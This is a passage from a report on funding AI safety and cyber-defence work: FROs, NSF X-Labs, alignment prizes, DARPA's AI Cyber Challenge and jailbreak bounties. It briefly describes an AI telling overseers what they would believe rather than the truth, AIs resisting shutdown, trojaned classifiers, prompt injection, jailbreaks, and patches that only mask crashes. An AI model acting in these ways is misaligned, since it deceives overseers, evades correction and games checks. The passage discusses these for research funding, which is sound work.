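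By January 2026 Bradley had grants from IFP and other donors to explore founding a non-profit. These grants are a sensible first step because a small team could translate one library and see whether its maintainers accept the result before anyone commits tens of millions of dollars.

### The federal version

The most consequential proposal came from Caleb Watney of IFP. An early version, rebuilding.tech's *Launching X-Labs for Transformative Science Funding*, proposed that the White House launch 20 independent laboratories by 2026, each with $10 million to $50 million a year from existing science budgets. Watney adapted the idea to AI for the Launch Sequence. IFP's *How X-Labs Can Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs* lists secure chip verification and pathogen monitoring among the projects that need such a laboratory.

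The National Science Foundation (NSF) took up the idea in December 2025 under the name Tech Labs, with up to $1 billion. In May 2026 NSF launched it as the NSF X-Labs initiative, with $1.5 billion over ten years.

Teams go through up to three phases, according to R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered*. In Phase 0, which was due to begin in December 2026, a team gets up to $1.5 million and nine months to plan. Teams that pass receive $10 million to $50 million a year for two to three years, and the best can then repeat that phase on the same terms. A team that completes all three phases could receive about $40 million to $300 million. At those amounts, the $1.5 billion would pay for only five teams at the top rate, or about 36 at the bottom.

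None of this money had gone to AI safety by November 2026, when NSF listed no awards. The five topics so far are scientific instruments, quantum systems, AI for physical systems, the step from biological sequence to function, and the physical limits of computation. None has AI safety in its title. The AI topic, which the agency now calls Super Intelligence for Physical Systems, could include some safety research but seems more likely to improve machines' capabilities. NSF described the five as its complete set for 2026 but has since asked the public for further topics, so advocates of chip verification could propose it as one.

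X-Labs' goals also differ from those of a typical FRO. NSF wants X-Labs to produce commercially viable platforms that private investors can take over. Rodriques had advised focusing on open tools and public goods instead, because the government already has many programmes for commercialization. A laboratory for verifying compliance with AI agreements might struggle to meet NSF's aim, since its main customers would be governments.

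### One team, one bet

One objection to FROs is that they concentrate risk. If an FRO's technical approach is wrong, or its founders fall out, most of $40 million may be lost. The same sum would fund 80 grants of $500,000, some of which would succeed.

The 80 grants would not work for some projects. For example, 80 groups with $500,000 each would not produce one well-maintained programming language. Where several approaches might work, a funder can reduce the risk by starting small. Ten teams in NSF's Phase 0 cost at most $15 million, and the agency can then drop the weak ones. In *A New Model for Science Funding* (Ruiz, 2026), Adam Russell, who runs X-Labs, says the initiative bets on teams more than on projects, but a team still has to show some technical progress in the nine months of Phase 0. Convergent wants to do something similar by giving projects just enough funding to attempt the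 first hard problems before it builds a full FRO.

The Lean FRO also publishes its code and proof format, so outsiders could write their own proof checkers, which reduce the damage from any mistake the FRO makes. A funder of safety tools could require the same openness and set aside a little money for people to look for errors in the main team's work.

In AI, companies may overtake an FRO before it finishes, because it may take a year to hire its staff and five to complete its work. ARIA feared this when it cancelled its machine-learning award. Lean, however, benefited from AI progress, because a reliable way to check proofs became more necessary as AI got better at writing them. An FRO therefore looks like a reasonable way to build tools that become more useful as AI improves, but a poor way to build abilities that AI companies are developing themselves. Marblestone and Gamick say FROs have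 generally recruited well but struggle to compete with big technology firms for some of the best-paid roles. Those are probably the roles an AI safety FRO would most need to fill.

Correa (2026), in *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need*, describes wider concerns about the federal programme. The MIT economist Pierre Azoulay doubts that government funding is the right way to expand independent laboratories, and others worry about lost university funding and weak public accountability. Correa replies that X-Labs takes about 2 percent of NSF's research budget, from a part of the agency that Congress created for such experiments. This answers the worry about university funding fairly well, at least at the programme's present size, but it does less to address accountability. Applicants for the quantum topic had to submit proposals by late July, before NSF had written the criteria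 for choosing which teams would advance to the expensive phase. Correa, who is chief executive of FAS and championed FROs from the beginning, acknowledges that the details are still to come and wants NSF to publish what each laboratory receives and produces.

### When the money ends

An FRO can finish its tool on time and still leave nobody to maintain it. The market failure that justified the original funding remains after five years, because users who would not pay to build a public good have little more reason to pay for its upkeep. Donors who funded the tool because it was new may not want to fund bug fixes.

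Convergent plans the handover early. Each FRO recruits a committee of experts to help get its work into use, and some can sell a service or pass their technology to a larger project. Handover is easier for a laboratory method that a company can sell than for free security software.

Lean should be one of the better cases. Its five-year term ends in 2028, and Marblestone says its software has helped create AI companies worth more than $1 billion. Those companies could easily afford to fund a team of 20, but each would prefer that another company pay. Gerko's $5 million, and another $5 million he gave at the same time for Mathlib, suggest that the project still depended heavily on one donor in its third year.

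The Great Refactor would face a harder version of the problem, because rewritten libraries need security updates for as long as anyone uses them. A donor could reserve part of the original grant for maintenance. Setting aside $5 million of $40 million would fund a team of four for five years at $250,000 per person per year, which may be enough to maintain a few important libraries but not 100 million lines of code.

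## Prizes for research ideas and results

A research prize is pull funding, unlike grants, directed programmes and focused research organizations. The sponsor announces a question and a sum of money, anyone may try, and only the winners get paid.

### Who enters a contest

Suppose n equally able people compete for a prize V. Each has a one-in-n chance of winning and expects V/n, so entering makes financial sense only if

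V / n > c

where c is the cost of an attempt. People keep entering until their expected winnings fall to about c, so a contest attracts roughly V/c entrants.

If an essay takes two days and its author's time is worth $400 a day, it costs $800 to write. In a contest with a $20,000 prize and 25 equally good entrants, each can expect to win $800 on average, which only just covers that cost. A year-long project costs perhaps $100,000 in salary, so the same prize wouldn't justify starting one even if the team were certain to win. To get five equally good teams to spend a year each, the sponsor would have to offer more than $500,000.

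The 24 essay writers put in a total of 48 days, about as much labour as $20,000 would buy in wages. But that labour is split into two-day pieces, which suits a sponsor who wants many independent ideas but doesn't help one who wants a working tool. Real contests can draw more people than the formula predicts, because entrants also care about their reputation or enjoy the problem. For a university team that was going to do the work anyway, c is little more than the time it takes to fill in the form.

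### Prizes for proposals

An early contest was the AI Alignment Prize, which Paul Christiano funded and Zvi Mowshowitz ran with Vladimir Slepnev. The first round, in the last two months of 2017, drew over 40 entries, and six winners shared $15,000, three times the planned sum, as Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano reported in *From Announcement*. The fourth round ran for more than five months in 2018 and drew only 10 entries, though the organizers paid out $20,000, according to Mowshowitz and Slepnev in *Announcement*. The average payment per entry had risen from under $375 to $2,000, which by the formula should have attracted more people. It probably didn't because the formula assumes that entrants are equally able, and people who had read the earlier winners' work knew they were not. One of the two first prizes in the fourth round went to Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who were already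 full-time alignment researchers.

Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit, which ran a much larger contest in early 2022 on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The problem is how to make an AI system honestly report what it knows. Suppose an AI guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. A thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera, playing a video of the diamond. The AI may know that the diamond is gone, but the people training it see only the camera footage. It could therefore learn to give the answer that a person watching the footage would believe, and training would reward that as much as the truth.

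Nobody could test a finished solution, so the judges checked proposals against a list of counterexamples. Under the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a training method earned $5,000 if it survived every counterexample already on the list and the judges had to think of a new one. A method the judges had not considered could earn $50,000 if it looked promising enough or if defeating it required a new idea.

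Sam Marks won a prize for proposing that training penalize abrupt changes of answer when the AI's internal state has barely changed. In his example, the screen goes up faster in each of a series of thefts, until it goes up between two frames of the video. An honest system gives much the same answer about the last two thefts, while a system that imitates the viewer switches from "stolen" to "safe". The judges' new counterexample was an AI that stores its knowledge as sentences, where a tiny change such as adding "not" describes a completely different world.

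The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* lists 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. No proposal won the maximum prize of $50,000. Several entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to the judges, but most explored approaches the organization had already thought about. The judges admitted they had made many fuzzy calls, applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and had no time to correct mistakes.

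The AI Alignment Awards, which closed in May 2023, asked for 500-word entries on two problems. One was goal misgeneralization, in which an AI system keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. The other was how to build a system that doesn't resist being shut down. The organizers advertised prizes of up to $100,000 but warned that most would be far smaller. Open Philanthropy supported the contest with $75,000. The judges chose seven winners from 118 submissions, and the prizes ranged from $5,000 to $16,000.

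The philosopher Elliott Thornley won the $16,000. He proved that under fairly weak conditions, a more useful agent will more often try to prevent or cause its own shutdown. He suggested training agents to have no preference between earlier and later shutdown. He has since published the theorems in a philosophy journal and, with colleagues, trained simple agents by this method. That is a respectable return on $16,000, although he already planned to continue the work when he entered.

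Another winning entry, on using language models to write tests for other language models, included 154 datasets. A $6,000 prize could not have paid for that much work, so it mostly rewarded something that would have existed anyway.

### Prizes for datasets and benchmarks

Entries to the Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022 were easier to check. Language models usually improve as they get bigger, and the organizers wanted tasks on which bigger models do worse. Contestants submitted at least 300 examples, and the organizers ran them on several families of models, including private models that contestants could not have tuned their examples to. Paid workers confirmed that the answers were right, because contestants could otherwise have won by marking true statements as false.

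*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the prize drew 99 submissions over two rounds. The sponsors had offered a grand prize of $100,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and ten third prizes of $5,000. They awarded only eleven third prizes, paying $55,000 of a possible $250,000. The tasks showed inverse scaling, but none demonstrated strongly enough that the failure would matter in real use. *Inverse Scaling Prize Second Round Winners* gives the same assessment.

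In one winning task, called hindsight neglect, the model must judge whether a bet was sensible. In the worked examples, the good bets happen to win and the bad ones lose. The test question then describes someone who won $5 on a bet with a 94 percent chance of losing $50. Small models answered at random, while larger ones followed the pattern of judging bets by their outcomes and labeled the bet sensible.

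Most of the findings did not last long. Within weeks of the contest's end, *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested the tasks on a Google model trained with about five times as much computing power as any in the contest. Performance still got steadily worse with size on only four of the eleven tasks, and including one example in the prompt stopped that steady decline. On six others, performance fell and then recovered, though the largest model often remained no better than the smallest. GPT-4 then did well on hindsight neglect. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) retested most of the tasks on models that reason before answering, and longer reasoning mostly helped or made no difference. It also introduces new tasks on which longer reasoning does harm, so the contest's general question remains relevant. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still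 uses hindsight neglect to explain inverse scaling.

The judges may have undervalued an entry on prompt injection, in which text that a model is supposed to process contains instructions that the model follows instead of its original ones. Larger models were more susceptible. The entry won $5,000, like the others. Less than three years later, a test of defences against prompt injection won $50,000 in another contest.

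That contest was SafeBench, for benchmarks that measure AI risks. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, ran it with money from Schmidt Sciences. Entrants had eleven months, from March 2024 to February 2025, according to the center's *$250K in Prizes*. Nearly 100 entered. The judges looked for a clear link to safety, results that are easy to evaluate, and a real benefit if models improved on the benchmark. Three winners received $50,000 and five received $20,000, according to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, so the sponsor paid out the whole $250,000.

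The winning benchmarks were substantial. AgentDojo, which covers prompt injection, has 97 realistic tasks and more than 600 security tests for AI agents. Cybench has 40 professional-level hacking exercises. The American and British AI safety institutes and Anthropic were already using Cybench when it won, which is better evidence of its value than a judge's opinion, but also a reason to doubt that the prize made much difference. Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize* describes a team of students and professors at two Stanford research centres, which had their own reasons to build Cybench. AgentDojo's developers had released it and presented it at a conference in 2024, as they recount in Invariant Labs' *Invariant Research wins first prize of Center for AI Safety competition* (2025).

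| Contest | Entries | Total paid | Average per entry | Days of work at $400 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, first round | Over 40 | $15,000 | Under $375 | Under 1 |
| AI Alignment Prize, fourth round | 10 | $20,000 | $2,000 | 5 |
| ELK | 197 | $274,000 | $1,390 | 3½ |
| Inverse Scaling Prize | 99 | $55,000 | $560 | 1½ |
| AI Alignment Awards | 118 | About $66,000 | $560 | 1½ |
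| SafeBench | Nearly 100 | $250,000 | About $2,500 | 6 |

Building 40 professional hacking exercises takes more than six days. Prizes of this size can pay for an essay or for the effort of tidying up and submitting existing work, but they can rarely pay for the work itself.

The largest advertised prize is also a poor guide to what an entrant can expect to win. ELK offered up to $50,000 and paid at most $20,000. The AI Alignment Awards offered up to $100,000 and paid at most $16,000, and the Inverse Scaling Prize offered up to $100,000 and paid at most $5,000. The sponsors were entitled to keep the money, but if top prizes regularly go unpaid, experienced researchers will discount the next announcement.

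### What a judge can check

The main difficulty with alignment prizes is that the field has few results a judge can verify. In a contest between working security systems, judges can check whether one system broke into another. They have no comparable test for a proposal to make a future AI honest, so they reward what looks promising to them.

Thane Ruthenis won $11,000 in the AI Alignment Awards for a proposal that one of the judges, John Wentworth, called not particularly promising. Wentworth added that Ruthenis recognized this, and praised Ruthenis's unusually strong grasp of one part of the problem. The decision is defensible as a way to find talented people, but it would be an odd way to buy solutions.

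The choice of judges then matters a great deal. When the AI Alignment Awards opened, Sam Bowman, a machine learning researcher who was helping with the Inverse Scaling Prize, warned that the contest would look "pretty fishy" to established researchers, because it offered large sums, used subjective criteria and drew its judges from a small circle. The organizers replied that nobody had yet defined the core problems well enough for precise grading. They were probably right, but the lack of clear definitions is also an argument for grants, where the funder can at least talk to the applicant and follow the work.

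Some contest organizers avoid the difficulty by planting the answer. In 2023 the organizers of an interpretability contest hid four trojans in an image classifier. A trojan is a secret rule that makes the classifier give a chosen wrong answer whenever a certain feature appears in the picture. Contestants had to identify the four features. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists five successful entries, two of which found all four. Each trojan carried a $1,000 prize, to be split among everyone who identified it. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* put the total prize pool at $8,000. Five teams sharing $4,000 would get an average of $800 each, so money probably wasn't their main reason for entering.

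Contestants and organizers may disagree about what counts as a solution even when the organizer built the answer into the puzzle. *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* describes two puzzles in which contestants had to find the rule that the organizer had used to label a network's training data. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both, but in one case they didn't find the rule. They instead explained how the network worked and argued that recovering the rule from it was impractical, which the organizer accepted.

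The 2026 contests show two ways to get results that a computer can score. Four years after ELK, the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offered at least $100,000 for better algorithms that estimate how simple neural networks with random weights behave. The organization no longer has to judge which idea sounds best. But a network with random weights has no learned knowledge to conceal, so the winning algorithm will still be several steps away from making an AI honest.

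The other contest, the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, stays closer to real models by using AI systems from a mathematics competition. Contestants must tell whether a model solved a problem by sound reasoning or relied on a misleading pattern, and they are ranked by their accuracy on unseen cases. Entries closed on 25 October, and the organizers planned a workshop on the results for 11 December. The announcement mentions no cash prize but offers contestants free use of up to 128 advanced AI chips if they submit a one-page plan. In the entry condition, this lowers c instead of raising V, which is probably the better choice when the price of computing is what keeps a good student from entering.

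Martian, an interpretability company, has offered the largest sum, $1 million for work on how models write code. It took applications until 1 February 2026 and planned to divide the money between grants for promising projects and awards for finished ones. It chose code because a computer can check whether a program works by running it. It also wants researchers to compare their tools with simple alternatives instead of with one another, and cites a Google DeepMind study in which a fashionable interpretability technique did worse than a basic classifier. These are good standards, but the decision still depends on a forecast of how much progress each paper could make on four broad problems, such as whether a method will work on larger models. By the entry condition, $1 million could support about five teams that each spend $200,000, which makes this the first prize in this section large enough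 to attract new projects of a year or more. The grants also help teams that don't have the savings to wait for an award.

### Do prizes find new people?

Many organizers would reply that they are looking for researchers as much as for results. The AI Alignment Awards said their main audience was people with no experience in alignment, and the Alignment Research Center wanted entrants to learn how it thinks about the problem. If a $274,000 contest brought in even five good researchers who would otherwise have done something else, it cost about $55,000 per researcher, less than a year's salary.

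Some winners did go on to do more alignment work. Ruthenis won an ELK prize the year before he received his $11,000. Marks, who was a doctoral student in mathematics when he won $20,000, now does alignment research at Anthropic. Jacob Hilton won at least $10,000 and later joined the Alignment Research Center itself, but he was already working on AI safety at OpenAI.

A contest open to everyone still tends to reward people who know the subject, as Hilton did. The ELK winners also include three DeepMind researchers who entered together. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, would have received $15,000 if he had not been on the centre's board.

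Success stories also don't show that the prize changed anyone's career, because someone able to win may well have entered the field anyway. A fairer test would compare people who narrowly won with people who narrowly missed. The ELK contest would allow this, since 24 entrants fell just short and received $1,000 each. If the winners were much more likely to be working on alignment today, the prize probably contributed. Nobody seems to have made this comparison, though it would take little more than a few days of looking people up.

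### Paying after the fact

With retroactive funding, a sponsor pays for work after it has proved useful. This is attractive because it is easier to recognize today which ideas from 2022 were good than it was to predict this in 2022.

Several sponsors have tried simple forms of retroactive prize. Distill, an online machine learning journal, announced annual prizes of $10,000 from 2018 for clear explanations published in earlier years, with an endowment large enough for twelve prizes. The Alignment Research Center gave four people a total of $11,000 for ELK ideas they had suggested before its contest. The largest share, $5,000, went to David Dalrymple, who later became the first director of Safeguarded AI. Open Philanthropy offered top prizes of $50,000 in its 2023 essay contest on AI risk, but paid $75,000 outside the contest for a forecasting study that already existed.

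A payment for finished work can't have caused that work. It affects only what people do next, and only if they expect similar payments in the future. They also need money to live on in the meantime.

Impact certificates are meant to solve that second problem by letting a researcher sell an investor the right to any future reward. Suppose a project costs $20,000 and has a one-in-four chance of success, and a foundation has promised to pay $120,000 for a success. The certificate is worth $30,000 on average, so an investor can give the researcher $20,000 now and expect to make $10,000. The researcher gets paid whatever happens, and the investor carries the risk. The foundation spends $10,000 more on average than it would with a grant, and in return an investor with money at stake chooses the project.

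Most of the trials have been small. In 2015 Christiano and the researcher Katja Grace bought certificates for finished projects with small amounts of their own money. In 2023 the funding platform Manifund let investors back forecasting projects, with the blogger Scott Alexander as the eventual buyer. The main exception, outside AI safety, is Optimism, a cryptocurrency network that has paid developers of useful free software tens of millions of dollars' worth of its own tokens for work they had already done. It can do this repeatedly because it issues the tokens.

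No buyer in AI safety has made a comparable commitment, so anyone who invests in a certificate is betting that one of a few foundations will want to buy it later. The collapse of the FTX Future Fund in 2022 will not have reassured investors. Waiting to judge results also helps less with alignment than with software. Anyone can count how many people use a program, but four years later it is still hard to say how much any ELK proposal has reduced the danger from AI.

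Then there is the question of whom to pay. One of the four people who received a retroactive ELK prize thought he would have been half as likely to have his idea if he had not read an earlier comment by Scott Viteri. He proposed a split using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each person adds over every order in which they could have joined. If Viteri comes first, he adds nothing, because without the prizewinner there is no proposal. If he comes second, he raises the chance of the idea from one half to one. His share is therefore

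½ × 0 + ½ × ½ = ¼

and the winner suggested giving him 25 percent of the money, according to a comment on the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. This was generous and quite sensible, but it relied on the winner's honesty and on his guess about his own mind. Viteri had presumably read other people's comments too.

A more serious objection is that certificates can reward projects that do more harm than good on average. Suppose a project has an even chance of preventing $100,000 of damage or causing $300,000 of it. On average it does $100,000 of damage, yet a certificate that pays out the full value of a success is worth $50,000, because the investor doesn't pay for any damage the project causes. Safety research that might also make AI more powerful can carry this kind of risk. A buyer could refuse to pay for any project that looked harmful at the outset, however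 well it turned out, but it would then have to assess how each project looked before it started, as a grant reviewer does.

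## Prize competitions and bounties for working cyber defences

Judges of alignment prizes mostly had to reward whatever looked promising to them. In software security, judges can often run a test instead, such as checking whether a malicious file crashes a program. DARPA based its AI Cyber Challenge on such tests. The competition ran from 2023 to 2025 with $29.5 million in prizes, more than a hundred times what SafeBench paid, and is the strongest trial so far of a prize for defensive AI.

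### Finding and repairing planted flaws

The organisers copied open-source programs that hospitals, utilities and other essential services depend on, and planted flaws in the copies. They wrote most of the flaws themselves, because an AI model might have memorised real ones from its training data. Each team built an AI system to find and repair the flaws. *PatchIsland* (2026) explains that teams could not intervene once their systems were running, so one failure could end a team's contest.

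If a program that reads PDF files contained a planted flaw, for example, a system earned points by submitting a file that made the program crash. It could also submit a patch, a change to the code meant to fix the flaw. The organisers' software rebuilt the program with the patch, reopened the file and ran the program's ordinary tests to check that the patch had not broken anything else. Systems earned further points for judging whether warnings from other security tools were genuine, and for linking all the evidence about one flaw in a single report.

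Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a study by organisers and members of three finalist teams, describe scoring rules based on how much of a developer's time each submission would save or waste. A crashing input earned up to 2 points and a working patch up to 6. A correctly linked report earned up to 7, and a wrongly linked one could cost as much. Late submissions earned as little as half the points of immediate ones. The rules also multiplied a system's points on each challenge by

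1 − (1 − a)^4

where a is the share of its submissions that were correct. A system that was right 90 percent of the time lost almost nothing, and one that was right half the time lost 6 percent. At 10 percent accuracy it would have lost two-thirds. The rule decided second place. Theori, a team of American and South Korean researchers, had more points than the New York firm Trail of Bits before penalties, but lost 16.3 of them for inaccuracy and finished 8.7 points behind. That cost Theori $1.5 million in prize money.

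### Why the scoring had to be automatic

The final lasted about 143 hours, and one system submitted more than 1,200 crashing inputs for a single flaw. A panel of judges could not have kept up with that volume. Automatic tests also let teams measure their progress while building, so they had some idea of their chances before spending more money. Entrants to the ELK contest, which had no such tests, could only guess what the judges would think.

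A patch can pass the tests without fixing the flaw. Team Atlanta, the eventual winner, gives the example of code that hides a crash by catching every error and carrying on. The organisers therefore also checked patches by hand after the contest. When Zhang and colleagues ran the coding agent Claude Code on the same planted flaws, 53 of its patches passed every automatic test, but reviewers rejected 20 of them. One faulty patch stopped a crash in an image program but produced the wrong colours at the edges. The review took about one person-week, which is a reasonable amount of work when millions of dollars depend on the result. A sponsor can automate most of the scoring and have experts check the patches that decide who wins.

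### Prize money that was partly a grant

| When | Amount | What released it |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | $1m to each of seven small firms | A paper describing the planned system |
| August 2024 | $2m to each of seven finalists | Score in the semifinal |
| August 2025 | $4m, $3m and $1.5m to the top three | Score in the final |
| After the final | $1.4m, or $200,000 per finalist | Putting the system to use in critical software |

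The first $7 million in prizes was effectively push funding. According to DARPA (2023), these prizes replaced a plan to use the government's ordinary research awards for small businesses. Government experts scored each proposal for feasibility, technical approach and plans for open-source release. Four of the seven firms that DARPA (2024) named reached the final, including Trail of Bits. The open competition found two of the three best teams, Team Atlanta and Theori, outside the seven, though the experts were choosing only among small businesses.

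The $2 million semifinal prizes rewarded results and funded the next year's work. $8.5 million, less than a third of the total, depended on the final. Paying in stages opened the competition to firms that could not have worked for two years on the chance of a prize.

Forty-two teams competed for $22.5 million, excluding the small-business awards, an average of about $540,000 each. That would pay two engineers $250,000 each for a year, which is enough to start a serious project. It would not cover Team Atlanta's roughly 30 people, about half of them doctoral students, so that team must have rated its chances well above average or had other reasons to enter. The sponsors also lowered the cost of taking part by letting each team in the final use $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credits for AI models.

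### What the systems achieved

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Nearly 40 | 7 |
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found by at least one system | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Repaired by at least one system | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

The semifinal used five programs, including the Linux kernel and the database SQLite. DARPA (2024) reports that one system found a real bug in SQLite. The final covered 54 million lines of code. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) describes the 68 percent repair rate as a share of the flaws that systems identified, but it is a share of all 63 flaws. The systems repaired 80 percent of the flaws they found, and took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch.

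Part of the improvement between rounds came from better rules. In the semifinal, a system had to produce its own crashing input before its patch could count, which penalised systems that were better at repair than at discovery. In the final, the organisers tested patches against every team's inputs. The totals also combine the work of seven systems, one of which, Buttercup, found 28 flaws and repaired 19, according to its developer, Trail of Bits (2025).

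DARPA put the average cost per task at $152. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines this as the cost of each successful submission, including crashing inputs and verdicts on warnings as well as patches. The seven teams spent $359,000 on computing and AI models, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 flaws they repaired. Trail of Bits spent $39,600, or about $2,100 per repair. None of these figures includes the cost of building the systems.

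The real flaws are better evidence of usefulness, because nobody had designed them to be found. DARPA counted 18 real flaws and 11 patches, and all the patches were for Java programs. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 flaws. *Hack to the Future*, which Woeste wrote for the non-profit that helped report the flaws to the software's maintainers, gives 27 candidates, all of which engineers could reproduce. Some turned out not to matter. For example, Apache POI's documentation tells users to expect any kind of error when it processes a document, so its maintainers don't treat such errors as security flaws. Maintainers had already fixed some of the others.

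### Why Team Atlanta won

Team Atlanta's members came from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities. Its system, Atlantis, scored 392.8 points, compared with 219.4 for Trail of Bits and 210.7 for Theori.

Atlantis combined language models with fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs and watches for crashes. Fuzzing's random changes rarely reach a flaw behind code that accepts only a strict format, such as a valid spreadsheet, but a language model can read the code and write a small program that produces valid inputs. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, ordinary fuzzing found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. Six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing missed.

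Buttercup used language models, mostly cheaper ones, only where traditional tools fell short. Theori's system relied much more on language models. According to Theori (2025), it could find a flaw and build an input that crashes the program without fuzzing.

Reliability affected the ranking more than any of these choices. Trail of Bits and Theori almost stopped scoring after the third and fourth of seven phases, probably because one program, Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space. Another team's main computer ran out of memory and never recovered. Team Atlanta had built three separate bug-finding systems so that no single failure would stop them all, but it still nearly failed. Hours before the deadline, the team discovered that its patching software ignored any file with "fuzz" in its path. The organisers had put "ossfuzz" in the project names in a test round, but they didn't use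 those names in the final.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied well-known techniques would have finished in the top three. A defence that has to run unattended needs this kind of reliable engineering, which contests between ideas don't reward.

### From competition code to usable tools

Finalists had to release their systems as open-source software to collect their prizes. Four did so on the day of the results, and all seven eventually did. But *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which examined the code more than half a year later, found the systems largely unusable outside the teams that had built them. The teams had made their software reliable in the competition environment, the only one where it would earn points. Atlantis, for example, needed more than 20 virtual machines in a cloud environment that the organisers had since shut down.

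Chin and colleagues had a stake in this finding because they were presenting a framework to fix the problem. Four teams had also published a version or instructions for use on a single machine. Still, the open-source condition made the code available but did not ensure that anyone would maintain it, a problem focused research organizations also face when their funding ends. Team Atlanta helped address this by giving $2 million, half of its final award, to a Georgia Tech laboratory to continue the work, and the laboratory built the framework. Georgia Tech (2026) reports that Atlantis now runs on laptops.

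By 2026 the systems were finding real flaws in widely used software. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reports that Team Atlanta found 25 flaws in 16 projects through the new framework. According to Woeste, maintainers had fixed nine of these and were working on eight more. The team behind FuzzingBrain, which came fourth, had found 62 flaws in 26 projects. Maintainers had confirmed 43 of those flaws and patched 36. Team 42-b3yond-6ug reported another 22, more than half in or around the Linux kernel.

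In nearly all these cases, a system's builders ran it on somebody else's software. Virtualization Review (2025) reported that Samsung had begun using Atlantis internally by September 2025, but Samsung was part of the winning team. Adoption by outsiders, which the last $1.4 million was meant to encourage, is much harder to find.

### What the prize added

The competition may have added little, because AI companies were about to produce the same abilities anyway. Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, correctly repaired 33 of the 63 planted flaws with a model that was available before the final. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeated the test with newer models. With default settings and no special instructions, the best agents repaired about 45, slightly more than all seven competition systems combined. The agents had an advantage, because the researchers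 gave them the input that triggered each crash, while the competition systems had to find it.

General models soon became strong at finding flaws too. Anthropic said in early 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source projects, as AWS recounts, and the later Claude Mythos found even more. By November, OpenAI had introduced a model designed to find and patch flaws, as Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*. Anyone starting today would probably build on one of these models instead of adapting Atlantis.

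The prize's most useful product was arguably its set of 63 flaws with known causes and working tests, which researchers can use to compare new systems. Team Atlanta's reviewers read all 630 patches that ten agent configurations produced, and found that even the best configuration got about a fifth of its apparently successful patches wrong. They also found that having a model choose among several agents' patches usually gave better results than relying on one agent. *Prism* (2026), an automatic repair system, fixed 77 of 92 flaws from the competition.

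Zhang and colleagues add that general models still make things up and give different answers on different runs, so the competition's methods for combining these models with traditional tools remain useful.

The second answer seems right about the tests and the first about the systems. In 2023 DARPA could not know how quickly general models would improve, and its programme manager said afterwards that the agency had not known whether the idea would work. But a prize is hard to redirect, because a sponsor that withdraws the money after announcing it breaks its word. ARIA, by contrast, cancelled an £18 million award when AI companies caught up with its plan. When technology is moving this fast, a sponsor would do better to run shorter contests and spend more on tests that stay useful after the winning systems are outdated.

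### Bounties

A bounty is a prize with no closing date. A software company promises to pay anyone who reports a genuine security flaw, usually with more money for more dangerous flaws. Payments range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. The company pays nothing to people who don't find a flaw, though it still spends time reading their reports. Normally only the first person to report a flaw gets paid, so several people may do the same work for one reward.

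AI companies offer similar bounties for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that would make a protected model answer all ten of a set of forbidden questions. The 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying without success, but the protected model also refused too many harmless questions to be practical. In February 2025 the company invited the public to attack a more usable version, and four people got through all eight levels of the test. Anthropic paid $55,000 for an estimated 3,700 hours of attempts, or about $15 an hour. Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI each offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks that would extract dangerous biological information.

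An unclaimed bounty is evidence of safety only if the reward was large enough to attract serious attempts. At $100 an hour, a one-in-five chance of $25,000 justifies 50 hours of work, and a well-funded attacker could spend far more. Judging a claim is also harder than checking for a crash, because a person or a model trained for the purpose has to decide whether the answers would help someone build a weapon.

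### When reports cost almost nothing

Suppose a bounty pays $1,000, and investigating a possible flaw takes a day of work worth $400. Investigating is worthwhile only if the resulting report has more than a 40 percent chance of being right. If an AI system can write the report for $1, a chance of one in a thousand is enough. A maintainer who spends half an hour on each report might then read for 500 hours to find one real flaw.

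Chin and colleagues report that the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on a vast number of devices, closed their bounty after AI-written submissions overwhelmed them. In October 2026, Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its open-source bounty. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, describes a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of them invalid, and a warning from Google in March about reports of bugs that did not exist. Cheaper models will make the problem worse if they are catching up at hacking, as Johnson (2026) reported in August in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*.

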